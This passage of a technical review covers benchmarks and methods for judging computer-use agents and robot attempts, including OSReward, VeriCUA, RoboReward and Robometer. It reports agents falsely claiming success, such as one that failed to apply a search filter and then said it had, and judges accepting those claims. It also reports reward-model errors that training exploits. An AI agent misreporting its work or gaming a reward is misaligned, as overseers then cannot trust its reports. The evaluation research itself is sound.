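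Adding irrelevant text also leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, as Liu, Guan and colleagues intended. It may teach an agent to find the important facts in a cluttered description, and could well teach a reward model to do the same. But describing the wallpaper in the hall doesn't change where the exits lead, so a reward model that rewards "right" would still be correct every time.

An experiment on reward models would have to vary the rules themselves. A developer could train one reward model in ordinary kitchens and another in kitchens with several different faults, using the same number of labelled attempts. Both would then score attempts in kitchens with a fault absent from both training sets, such as a fridge that no longer cools. Comparing their success and failure recalls would show whether the second model had learned to check results in general or only to recognise the faults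 in its training data.

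## Judging agents on real software and live websites

A computer-use agent operates a browser, phone or desktop program by clicking and typing on the screen, as a person would. Most judges of these agents are vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. For each attempt, the input can include the instruction, a screenshot from every step, the agent's actions and any reasoning the agent wrote. Attempts can run to 100 steps, so developers often give the judge only some of the screenshots.

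Even a complete set of screenshots may not show whether an agent succeeded. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that types the right spreadsheet formula but closes the window without saving the file, and another that edits an image but never exports it. Both attempts fail, though every screenshot looks right. Successes can be just as hard to confirm. In *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025), an agent correctly compressed an image to under 600 kilobytes, but no screenshot shows the file size.

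A verifier can check the result by opening the saved file, but it needs access to the machine, so it can't grade recordings of past runs. Tasks with many acceptable results are also hard to check this way. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a logo, which can meet the request without being identical to any reference image.

Verifiers also make mistakes. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) asked experts to label 1,302 attempts at web tasks and compared the labels with the official verifiers' results. The verifiers accepted only 55.9% of the true successes. For example, a verifier that requires the exact answer "Acadia National Park" rejects a full sentence containing that name. Such errors can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL had success rates of 42% and 33% according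 to the experts, but 26% and 29% according to the verifiers.

### OSReward and its hard subset

Sun and colleagues built OSReward to test judges on new attempts that people had carefully labelled. Annotators wrote about 1,500 task instructions, and other annotators screened them and kept about 800. Agents from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families attempted the tasks on live websites, an Android emulator, Ubuntu and Windows. An automatic filter removed runs that broke for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as websites blocking automated visitors.

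Three annotators labelled each of the remaining 1,128 attempts and all agreed on 75% of them. Two senior reviewers settled the rest. The team discarded 109 attempts with quality problems, leaving 1,019.

Each of the 27 judges tested received the instruction, the full text of the agent's actions and reasoning, and the last five screenshots. The table shows a selection of the judges.

| Judge | Accuracy, full set | Success recall | Failure recall | Accuracy, hard subset | Success recall | Failure recall |
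|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 96.6% | 79.8% | 57.0% | 86.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
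| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

Sun and colleagues chose the 284 attempts in the hard subset from 373 candidates, most of which the annotators had disagreed about. Senior reviewers re-examined every candidate and corrected 18 labels. They left out 89 candidates, either because the disagreement didn't reflect real difficulty or to keep the intended mix of platforms and outcomes. The researchers also deliberately raised the share of failures from 57% to 70%.

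With that many failures, a judge that rejects everything would score about 70%, the same as Claude Opus 4.8, so balanced accuracy is a fairer measure. Averaged over all 27 judges, accuracy falls from 84% on the full set to 52% on the hard subset, while balanced accuracy falls from 85% to 60%. The hard attempts really are harder to judge, but part of the drop in accuracy comes from the larger share of failures, which lenient judges tend to accept.

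Reviewers chose the hard attempts for their difficulty from the same collection of websites, programs and agents as the others, so the drop does not measure how a judge's accuracy changes over time. The published results imply that Claude Opus 4.8 was right on about 97% of the other 735 attempts, and the average judge on about 96%. To measure change over time, researchers would have to give the same judge random samples of attempts from different dates.

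Earlier benchmarks reported lower scores, probably in large part because the judge models were weaker. None of the 12 judges in *AgentRewardBench* exceeded 70% precision, the share of accepted attempts that actually succeeded. GPT-4o, the only judge model tested in both *AgentRewardBench* and OSReward, reached 69.8% in *AgentRewardBench*. Its recalls in OSReward imply a precision of about 70%, compared with 86% for Claude Opus 4.8. The close match between GPT-4o's two results may be partly a coincidence, since precision also depends on how often the agents succeed.

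### Why judges accept failed attempts

The main problem is that judges accept failures as successes. Across the 27 judges, Sun and colleagues counted about three accepted failures for every rejected success. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. Two-thirds of all mistakes came from accepting tasks that the agent had left incomplete.

To find out what the verdicts depend on, the researchers changed one part of the input at a time.

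| Change | Verdicts that changed | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's actions and reasoning | 22.7% | 7.2 points |
| Remove the reasoning but keep the actions | 11.6% | 1.8 points |
| Show different screenshots, or remove the marker for clicks | 5–7% | Under 0.5 points |
| Same input, with some randomness in the judge's answer | 6–9% | Almost none |

Changing the screenshots had no more effect than rerunning the same judge with some randomness. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screen, so a confident claim of success can fool them. In one example, the task required the agent to run "git status". The command never appeared in the terminal, but the agent's account made the attempt look complete.

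The comparison between text and images is uneven, however. One test removed all the text, while the others only replaced some screenshots or varied their number. The judge always had at least one image, so the results don't show how well it would do with none. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues did test an older judge, GPT-4o mini, without images. Removing the final screenshot lowered its precision from 64.5% to 60.7% and its success recall from 78.3% to 73.9%. These small losses support the view that judges make little use of images.

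The percentages in the table also don't show which way the verdicts changed. A more direct test would edit only the agent's final claim of success and count how many rejections became acceptances.

One case in *AgentRewardBench* fits this explanation. An agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the GPT-4o judge repeated the claim and accepted the attempt. A general warning is apparently not enough to prevent this, because the OSReward prompt already tells judges that the history may wrongly claim success. Removing the text lowers accuracy, most of all on the web, where the last few screenshots may not show what the agent typed earlier.

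Judges also accept failures when the record contains no reasoning, so misleading claims are not the only cause. In *AgentHorizon*, people recorded themselves carrying out pairs of similar tasks, and the researchers then swapped the instructions within each pair, so that each recording shows competent work on the wrong task. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted one recording in which the person posts an update to a company-wide Slack channel that the instruction didn't mention. On the harder part of the benchmark, Qwen 3.6 27B read the recordings directly and accepted 38% of the failures. GPT-5.5 with a set of coding tools accepted 10%, but rejected 28% of the successes.

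Most mistakes come from misinterpreting evidence that the judge has. *CUARewardBench* examines 53 errors by its best judge and attributes 36% to faulty reasoning and 30% to misreading the screen. Only the error on the image-compression task was unavoidable, because the screenshots lacked the necessary information.

### Platforms and length

On OSReward's hard subset, judges were least accurate on Windows and most accurate on mobile. They caught planning mistakes, which often appear in the agent's text, more reliably than misread screens and misplaced clicks.

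The difference may come from the length of the attempts rather than the operating system. Mobile attempts often take about a dozen steps, while desktop ones can take 100, so the last five screenshots cover much less of a long attempt. Sun and colleagues also tested eight judges on OSWorld, an older benchmark of desktop tasks. Once attempts exceeded 16 steps, the judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failures they accepted rose from 20% to 37%. Adding screenshots doesn't seem to solve this. Varying the number from one to sixteen on OSReward changed accuracy by two or three points, with no clear trend.

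### The limits of voting

In OSReward, a vote among the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about one point, at several times the cost. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right 97% of the time, but these judges tend to fail on the same attempts. Pairs of top judges had an agreement of about 0.71, measured by Cohen's kappa.

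Sun and colleagues also found that for 99% of attempts, at least one judge in the pool was right. They take this as a reason to weight judges by confidence instead of counting votes. But the 99% is weak evidence that better weighting would help. Verdicts are binary, so a judge that accepts everything and a judge that rejects everything would together reach 100%.

Voting is more useful when split votes can be left without a verdict. *CUARewardBench* tests seven models on 272 attempts from OSWorld. Combining three set-ups (two models, one of them with two different prompts) by majority vote gave an accuracy of 83.1%, against 82.0% for the best single set-up. Accepting only unanimous verdicts raised accuracy to about 92%, but left roughly a third of the attempts without a verdict. That loss may be acceptable when collecting training data, but a measurement of an agent's success rate can't simply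 leave out the hard cases.

### Training OS-Shepherd

Training a specialised judge on narrow data can make it less accurate than the model it started from. *CUARewardBench* evaluates a 7-billion-parameter judge that other researchers had trained on 860 attempts at 43 tasks in the Chrome browser. Across ten categories of software, the judge's accuracy was 54.8%, compared with 59.6% for the original model with the same prompt. The trained judge accepted only 20% of the attempts that had actually succeeded.

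Sun and colleagues used much broader data to train OS-Shepherd, a pair of open-weight judges with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters. They took the labels from the agreement of other judges:

1. They collected attempts by agents from five model families and added existing public collections.
2. Several strong judges scored the attempts, with different selections of screenshots, producing 321,631 verdicts.
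3. The researchers kept an attempt only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. About 85% of the attempts passed.
4. They paired each label with the written reasoning of a judge that agreed with it, usually Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This produced about 96,600 training examples from 70,000 attempts. Requiring the judges to agree removes many doubtful labels, but if they all mistake a failure for a success, it still enters the data as a success. The requirement also excludes attempts the judges disagree on, which may be the most instructive.

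In the first stage of training, the model learned to reproduce the reasoning and verdicts. The second stage used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 attempts, most of them false successes that the model usually misjudged but sometimes got right. The model produced eight verdicts for each attempt. A correct verdict earned 1, a wrong one in the right format earned 0.1, and anything in the wrong format earned 0. Training then favoured verdicts that scored above the average for the eight. If three are correct and the other five are wrong but in the right format, the average is about 0.44, so training favours the correct ones. Attempts that the model sometimes gets right are useful because it has no better answer to learn from when all eight verdicts are wrong in the same way.

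| Model | Success recall, full set | Failure recall, full set | Balanced accuracy, full set | Accuracy, hard subset | Balanced accuracy, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 98.9% | 59.9% | 79.4% | 39.4% | 55.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 60.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, before training | 92.4% | 74.5% | 83.5% | 51.1% | 60.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.0% | 86.2% | 85.6% | 62.7% | 64.3% |

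Training made both models much stricter. On the hard subset, the smaller model's accuracy rose by 21 points but its balanced accuracy by only 6, so most of the gain came from rejecting more attempts on a set where most attempts fail. Sun and colleagues say that the first stage of training produced most of the improvement in accuracy, while reinforcement learning mainly raised failure recall and lowered success recall.

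OS-Shepherd's main advantage is its price. A short reinforcement learning run might need 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B and about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers also say that the 9-billion-parameter model leads every similarly priced judge on the hard subset. This is true of accuracy (60.2%, against 57.0% for Gemini 3 Flash), but Gemini 3 Flash has higher balanced accuracy (65.2%, against 61.9%). OS-Shepherd is probably still the better choice for filtering the attempts of an agent that usually fails, because it catches 58% of the hard failures, compared with 44% for Gemini 3 Flash.

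### Transfer to other benchmarks

Sun and colleagues then tested OS-Shepherd on OSWorld, WebArena and AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, using each benchmark's own verifiers as the reference. Among open-weight judges, the two OS-Shepherd models agreed most closely with the verifiers on OSWorld and AndroidWorld. On WebArena, their agreement with the verifiers was close to that of the leading commercial models.

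OS-Shepherd-9B's strictness transferred more than its ability to tell successes from failures. On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, it caught far more failures than the general Qwen models. It recognised somewhat fewer successes elsewhere, and its balanced accuracy stayed roughly flat. Stricter judgement is still useful when false successes would otherwise enter the training data.

The test tasks were held out from training, but the environments were only partly new. The training data included attempts on WebArena's self-hosted sites and a mobile collection built around AndroidWorld's software. The team also built its Ubuntu machines by extending existing set-ups, including OSWorld's. The results are therefore good evidence that OS-Shepherd can judge new tasks, but weaker evidence that it can judge unfamiliar software.

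Mistakes in the verifiers complicate the comparison further. A verifier that rejects valid successes, as WebArena's often do, makes a strict judge look more accurate than it is. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in attempts where their own judge disagreed with the reference label. A separate model, given both verdicts without their sources, agreed with their judge in 63% of these cases. That model can also be wrong, but the result suggests that many of the disagreements come from errors in the labels.

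Human labels also depend on the standard used. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 30 attempts that the *AgentRewardBench* experts had called successful, and judged 8 of them failures under their own guidelines. In a separate experiment, annotators changed about 17% of their outcome verdicts after reading a model's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. Some had probably missed a real mistake, but others may have deferred to the model.

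### Judges that look for evidence

The strongest judges in OSReward date from April and May 2026. Several later studies let the judge search for evidence instead of giving it a fixed set of screenshots. VeriCUA first inspects the recording or the machine and lists what the task requires. It then looks for evidence on each requirement and never counts the agent's claims as proof.

Running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, VeriCUA scored 73.1% on OSReward's hard subset, above Claude Opus 4.8's 69.7%, but its balanced accuracy was slightly lower, at 69.2% against Claude's 69.7%. Running on Gemini 3 Flash, it scored 70.4%, compared with 57.0% when Sun and colleagues used the same model as an ordinary judge. Balanced accuracy rose much less, from 65.2% to 68.3%. Much of the improvement on recordings again comes from greater strictness, since the published figures imply that failure recall rose from 44% to about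 74% while success recall fell from 86% to about 63%.

The results are better when VeriCUA can inspect the computer after the attempt, including its files and databases. The table compares VeriCUA with an ordinary judge. Both use Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model and are scored against the benchmarks' verifiers. ScienceBoard is a benchmark of scientific software.

| Environment | Failures accepted, ordinary judge | Failures accepted, VeriCUA | Success recall, ordinary judge | Success recall, VeriCUA |
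|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 7.7% | 69.7% | 87.9% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 13.9% | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 5.4% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

VeriCUA accepted far fewer failures while recognising about as many successes, or more. It therefore told the two apart better, as one would expect if the saved files contain facts that the screenshots lack. It gave no verdict on 18% to 30% of the attempts, and the table counts these as rejections. The method needs access to the machine, so it can't check old recordings or data held on someone else's website.

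Coding tools don't help every judge. In *AgentHorizon*, where attempts typically have 121 steps, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy was 68.6% when it read the record directly and 80.9% when it could search the record with coding tools. With the same change, Qwen 3.6 27B's fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. *AgentHorizon* changed several things at once, including how the judge selected screenshots and managed its memory, so the cause of these differences isn't clear.

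Upgrading the model behind a judge can also change how strict the judge is without making it much more accurate. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in an existing web judge, the share of failures it accepted fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of successes it rejected rose from 24% to 44%. Their own system writes specific criteria for each task and finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. With GPT-5.2, it accepted 1% of failures in one set of 140 attempts and 8% in another set of 106. It rejected almost a third of the successes in both sets.

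*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) reports results for models released after the OSReward study. A judging system called Sauron reached 97% accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 96% with Claude Opus 5. Another system using GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 53%, so the judging procedure mattered a great deal. The number of errors implies that the test had more than 2,000 verdicts, so it was not the OSReward test, and the 97% can't be compared directly with OSReward's 89.7%.

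## Judging robots in new scenes and on new bodies

Robots rarely describe their actions in text, so a reward model for a robot usually has only the instruction and a video of the attempt. Without such text, false claims of success can't mislead it, as they often mislead judges of computer-use agents. But it must determine from the video whether a gripper closed on a drawer handle or just beside it, and the camera may not show that clearly.

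In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to judge robot videos. The model reads the instruction, looks at frames from the video and gives a score from 1 to 5 based on the state of the scene at the end. The table gives illustrative examples for the instruction "put the cup on the plate".

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal | The robot moves a spoon instead |
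| 2 | A small but insufficient change | The robot pushes the cup slightly closer to the plate |
| 3 | Good progress, but with a major requirement or several requirements unmet | The cup ends up next to the plate |
| 4 | Right place and intent, with one minor requirement unmet | The cup is on the plate, but the gripper is still holding it |
| 5 | All requirements met | The cup is on the plate |

The researchers chose this scale after an experiment in a simulator of robot-arm tasks. Policies trained on a learned progress score did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true reward, and much better than those trained on a learned yes-or-no score. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous score, and people can label them more consistently.

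A cup on a plate is a success whichever arm put it there, so a new scene, camera or robot usually changes only how the result looks. A new camera can also hide the result, as when a camera on the gripper loses sight of the plate because the arm has moved away. Occasionally the viewpoint changes the correct score. The labelling rules define left and right from the robot's base, or from the camera if the base is out of view. When the camera is the reference, filming the same attempt from the opposite side can turn "left of the plate" into "right of the plate". A new robot may fail in ways that no training video showed, and a new task requires the model to work out from the task's wording what the finished state should look like.

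### Making failures out of successful videos

A reward model needs examples of failure in its training data, but most large robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues took up to 1,200 episodes from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations by 22 kinds of robot, and gave every episode a score of 5. They added data from RoboArena, in which people test robot policies on one type of robot arm and score the policies' progress. RoboArena contains many natural failures, but they all come from that type of arm.

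To get failures on the other robots, the researchers kept the successful videos and changed the instructions:

1. GPT-5 mini describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. It plans other instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all.
3. A second language model writes one instruction for each score from 1 to 4.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the set and rejects it if the scores don't fit the video.

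A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove is a partial success if the task was to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if the task was to clean the pot.

The researchers also cut successful videos short at an early, middle or late point and kept the original instruction. Relabelling gives the same video different scores, so the model has to take the instruction into account. A shortened video has the same instruction and scene as the full one but a different score, so the model also has to look at how far the robot got. Neither method shows a robot dropping something or knocking it over, because the robot in these videos is always competently doing either another task or only part of the right one.

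The resulting collection has 45,072 examples for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL, an open-weight vision-language model, on the training examples produced two reward models, RoboReward 4B and RoboReward 8B, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

The test set, RoboRewardBench, contains only examples whose scores a person confirmed. Its labels are therefore more trustworthy than the training labels, but the person saw the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasoning before deciding. Rosset and colleagues found, in work on computer-use agents, that reading a model's reasoning can change an annotator's verdict. Discarding disputed examples may also have made the test easier than real use.

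### New instructions, familiar robots

RoboRewardBench tests new tasks on robots that also appear in the training data, often in the same laboratory and from a similar camera position. No task description appears in both the training and the test data, but each of the benchmark's 23 subsets comes from a dataset that also supplied training videos.

The table shows the mean absolute error of some of the 22 models tested. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2.

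| Model | Overall | RoboArena | Two-armed xArm robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 | 1.394 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 | 1.592 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 | 1.282 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 | 1.789 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, no reward training | 0.892 | 0.847 | 1.085 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 | 2.070 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, no reward training | 1.032 | 0.929 | 1.000 |

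RoboReward 8B had the lowest overall error, but its error ranged from 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place tasks to 1.394 on the two-armed robot. Its error was lower than before reward training on 19 subsets, the same on one and higher on three, including the two-armed robot, where it had been 1.085.

None of the 22 models had an error below 1.0 on the two-armed subset. The second arm is an obvious possible cause. The make of arm is not the problem, because the easiest subset uses a single arm from the same xArm family. But the two-armed subset also involves reaching for and unfolding a towel, filmed by a camera on the robot, and the cloth or the unusual view could explain the errors just as well. The subset supplied only 161 training examples, though a small number doesn't always lead to a large error. Another robot with 97 training examples had an error of 0.493.

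GPT-5 mini's second place deserves some suspicion because the same model planned the relabelled instructions and checked the scores. On RoboArena, where people gave the original scores, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than a Qwen3-VL 8B model that had no reward training.

### What a test on one platform would have missed

Lee and colleagues retrained the 4B model without the artificial failures to see how much those failures mattered. The last column is calculated from the other two, since the overall error weights each subset equally.

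| Training data for the 4B model | Overall error | RoboArena | Mean of the other 22 subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.85 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 | 1.09 |
| No shortened or relabelled videos | 1.450 | 0.797 | 1.48 |
| No reward training | 1.032 | 0.929 | 1.04 |

Training without any artificial failures left the error on RoboArena almost unchanged, at 0.797 compared with 0.806 when they were included, but raised the overall error from 0.845 to 1.450. It made the model much worse on the other robots than it had been before training. A developer who tested only on RoboArena would have seen the error fall from 0.929 to 0.797 and might have concluded that RoboArena's natural failures were enough.

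The researchers attribute this to RoboArena covering only one platform, so its failures don't prepare the model for failures elsewhere. Without the artificial failures, every training video from outside RoboArena also had a score of 5, so a model could do well in training by examining the outcome only when the video looked like RoboArena and answering 5 otherwise. A test on RoboArena can't reveal this shortcut, because a model using it would still examine the outcomes of those videos.

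The ablation is less informative about natural failures on other robots. Outside RoboArena, the test failures came from the same relabelling and shortening as the artificial training failures, so a model trained on those had an advantage on this test. In RoboArena, where the failures are natural, adding artificial failures to the training data made no real difference. Showing that artificial failures help more widely would require tests on natural failures recorded on other robots.

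### Training a real robot arm on the scores

Lee and colleagues also used RoboReward 8B to train a WidowX robot arm on two new tasks: moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. They started reinforcement learning from a policy that had learned from demonstrations and rarely succeeded. The table gives success rates over 20 trials per task.

| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
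|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The gains with RoboReward are far too large to be chance. It did worse than human rewards by only five trials on one task and two on the other, so that difference is less certain. The tasks and settings were new to the reward model, but its training data included 3,826 examples from a dataset for the same robot, the WidowX, so these results don't show that the model works on an unfamiliar robot.

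Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for reasoning about robots, made some basic mistakes. It scored an attempt that left the drawer closed 5 and one that opened it 2. It also gave a 5 when the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel. When asked to describe the first video, it identified the objects correctly but described a grasp and a pull that the video didn't clearly show. The researchers suggest that the model fills in a typical sequence of events instead of tracking what happened.

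In simulation, reward models with lower errors on held-out attempts tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 across three tasks. This is decent evidence that measuring accuracy is useful when the test attempts resemble the ones the model will score in use. It doesn't establish that a model's overall score on RoboRewardBench predicts how useful it will be on a particular new robot.

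### Robots absent from the training data

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, tested that case more directly. They collected videos at three universities, in scenes absent from the training data of every model they compared. Three of the robots in the videos were absent from Robometer's training data.

Robometer starts from the same 4-billion-parameter model as RoboReward 4B but has three outputs. For each frame it estimates progress from 0 to 1 and the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one shows the better attempt. The training loss adds the errors on all three:

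L = L_preference + L_progress + L_success

Videos of successful attempts get the same t/T progress labels that Shen and colleagues used for text tasks. Videos of failed attempts have no such label, because a robot that drops a cup halfway has no obvious percentage of progress. The comparison output doesn't need one, since anyone can say that a successful attempt is better than a failed one without scoring either. This let the researchers use many failures that earlier methods had to discard. Their training set has over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot.

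They also made artificial comparisons. Some pair a video of the right task with a video of another task, much as relabelling does. Others pair a successful video with a version that runs partly backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

The test measures how well the final scores rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

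| Robot | In the training data? | RoboReward 4B | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka, University of Southern California | Yes | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Franka, MIT | Yes | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| xArm | Yes | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Koch, two arms | No | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Trossen, two arms | No | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| SO-101, one arm | No | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Mean | | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Robometer's average was about the same on the three new robots (0.64) as on the familiar ones (0.65). RoboReward 4B's average was lower on the new robots, at 0.46 compared with 0.55. For both models, the easiest robot to judge was a new one with a single arm, and the two-armed robots were among the hardest. Having two arms may therefore make a robot harder to judge than being new does. But each robot performed different tasks, and several of the video sets are small. The study's total is 976 videos in one place and 571 in another.

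RoboReward 8B averaged 0.47, slightly below the 4B version, although it had been clearly more accurate on RoboRewardBench. Its advantage on new tasks with familiar robots apparently didn't carry over to these scenes. However, the measures differ, and τ puts both RoboReward models at a disadvantage. They have only five possible scores, so they often score two attempts the same, and ties get no credit under τ.

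When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data alone, its τ was 0.55, so the training method accounts for roughly a third of its lead over RoboReward 4B and the larger dataset for the rest.

These videos also include natural failures on several robots, which the RoboReward ablation lacked. Robometer's τ fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when the backwards videos were removed, and to 0.56 when the pairs with different tasks were removed. Artificial failures do seem to help a reward model recognise real ones, even on unfamiliar robots.

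The researchers then used each reward model to train a Franka arm to move a bowl from a cluttered dish rack to the table. The reward model also determined when an attempt had succeeded and could end. Over 20 trials, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward 4B. During training, RoboReward marked 6 attempts as successful correctly and 45 wrongly, often when the robot had picked up the wrong object. Robometer marked 18 attempts as successful, all correctly.

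The policy improved even though about seven in eight declared successes were false. These errors may have done less damage because the reward also depended on the score at every step and the training method could only steer an existing policy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, which learned to score finished attempts but here had to score unfinished ones repeatedly, with a single mistaken score of 5 enough to end an attempt.

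Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, while RoboReward produced no improvement. RoboReward often gave the full score when the corn landed near the pot, which moved the robot on to the second stage.

Any model that relies on video may be unable to detect some failures. Liang and colleagues point out that Robometer can't detect contact forces or an unstable grasp until something visibly goes wrong. It also processes only a sample of the frames, so it may miss a brief but decisive event in a long task.

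### Why rising scores on successful videos prove little

A common test of robot reward models is whether their scores rise steadily during a successful attempt. A model that only measured elapsed time would score perfectly, but it would give a failed attempt the same rising scores. In the Robometer study, a version trained only to predict progress in successful videos followed time closely on most of the new robots, but its τ was only about 0.3. Learning from comparisons raised τ to just over 0.5, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

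This weakness affects some of the evidence on moving from simulation to the real world. Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, trained a small reward model on 24 simulated tasks. The model combines images from two cameras with the instruction and outputs a single score s. A simulator supplies the true reward at every step, so the training can use pairs of states whose correct order is known. The loss for a pair is

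log(1 + exp(−(s_better − s_worse) / τ))

where τ is now a constant that sets how sharply the loss penalises a wrong order. The loss is small when the better state has a much higher score.

One task was picking up a cube in a simulated copy of the researchers' laboratory, seen from varied camera angles. The researchers then recorded expert attempts on the real robot and plotted the model's scores. The curves had a sensible shape, so the model evidently got something useful from real images. But the researchers had no true rewards for the real robot, so the plots can't show how accurate the scores are. They also can't show whether a dropped cube would lower the scores, because every attempt was by an expert.

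Krack and colleagues did measure accuracy for changes within the simulator. New wordings of the instructions lowered the share of correctly ordered pairs by only 0.002. When they trained the model on opening a drawer and tested it on closing one, that share fell from 0.93 to 0.51, where guessing gives 0.5. They attribute the drop to the true reward for closing, which is mostly either zero or one, while the model gives gradual scores. That difference would certainly lower agreement within long stretches of equal reward, but it explains near-chance performance less convincingly if the test left out pairs with equal rewards, as their main test did. The model did better on expert attempts alone, where Kendall's τ fell from 0.94 to 0.72.

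In their reinforcement learning experiments, they kept the simulator's true success signal and added the model's score only as a shaping potential, so wrong scores shouldn't change the best policy. This guarantee doesn't strictly hold when the cameras miss part of the state. It also requires a reliable success signal, which a new real-world task may lack.

Tang, Shang and colleagues (2025) took another approach to new scenes in *RoboScape-R*, training two video-prediction models. One predicts what the camera will see after each action, so the policy can practise without a physical simulator. The other generates a picture of the completed task from the opening image and the instruction. The reward combines how closely the current view matches that picture with a prediction of whether the task is done.

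The training and test scenes came from the same simulator, but the test scenes had different objects or combinations of objects and containers. Policies trained this way did much better in new scenes than policies trained directly in the simulator. For a large pretrained policy, the success rate rose from 54.5% to 84.1% for picking and placing objects, and from 39.6% to 85.8% for pulling them.

These figures don't show that the learned reward was more accurate. Tang and colleagues found that the simulator's hand-written reward, which the comparison policies learned from, also worked well in new scenes. A more likely explanation for the figures is that the video models let the policy practise in many scenes instead of one, which they also mention. Their direct comparison of the rewards shows curves for only one successful attempt. The physics also stayed the same throughout, as in other fixed-rule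 simulators.

A generated picture would face further difficulties on real robots. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that goals given as images can be sensitive to the viewpoint, the robot's body, the objects' appearance and the layout of the scene. They also caution that a reward can improve a policy without representing progress accurately.

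*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 24 data sources to estimate how far through a task each frame is, in steps of 0.1. Training reduced its mean absolute error on held-out data from 0.378 to 0.302, but raised the share of exactly right answers only from 13.1% to 13.9%. Always answering 0.5 would give a lower error, about 0.27, if the test frames were spread evenly through the videos, as the training frames were.

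Even so, the progress scores improved policies on held-out simulated tasks and on all four real tasks the researchers tried with two robots. A constant score of 0.5 could not have done that, because it would be the same whatever the robot did. Scores that are often wrong can still guide training if they tend to rise as the robot gets closer to the goal, and the average error largely doesn't measure this tendency.

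## Training the agent and its reward model together

A reward model that is accurate on recorded attempts can become much less accurate once an agent trains on its scores. Training makes high-scoring attempts more common, and some attempts score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. If the developer keeps the reward model's parameters fixed during training, nothing corrects these errors as they become more common.

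### How selection finds rare errors

Suppose 1% of an agent's attempts are false successes that the reward model scores 1.0, 39% are true successes that it scores 0.9, and 60% are obvious failures that it scores 0.1. With an acceptance threshold of 0.5, the reward model classifies 99% of attempts correctly. But best-of-N selection picks a false success whenever at least one appears among the N attempts, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ.

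| Attempts per task | Chance of at least one false success | Average score of the chosen attempt | Chance that the chosen attempt truly succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.42 | 39% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.84 | 87% |
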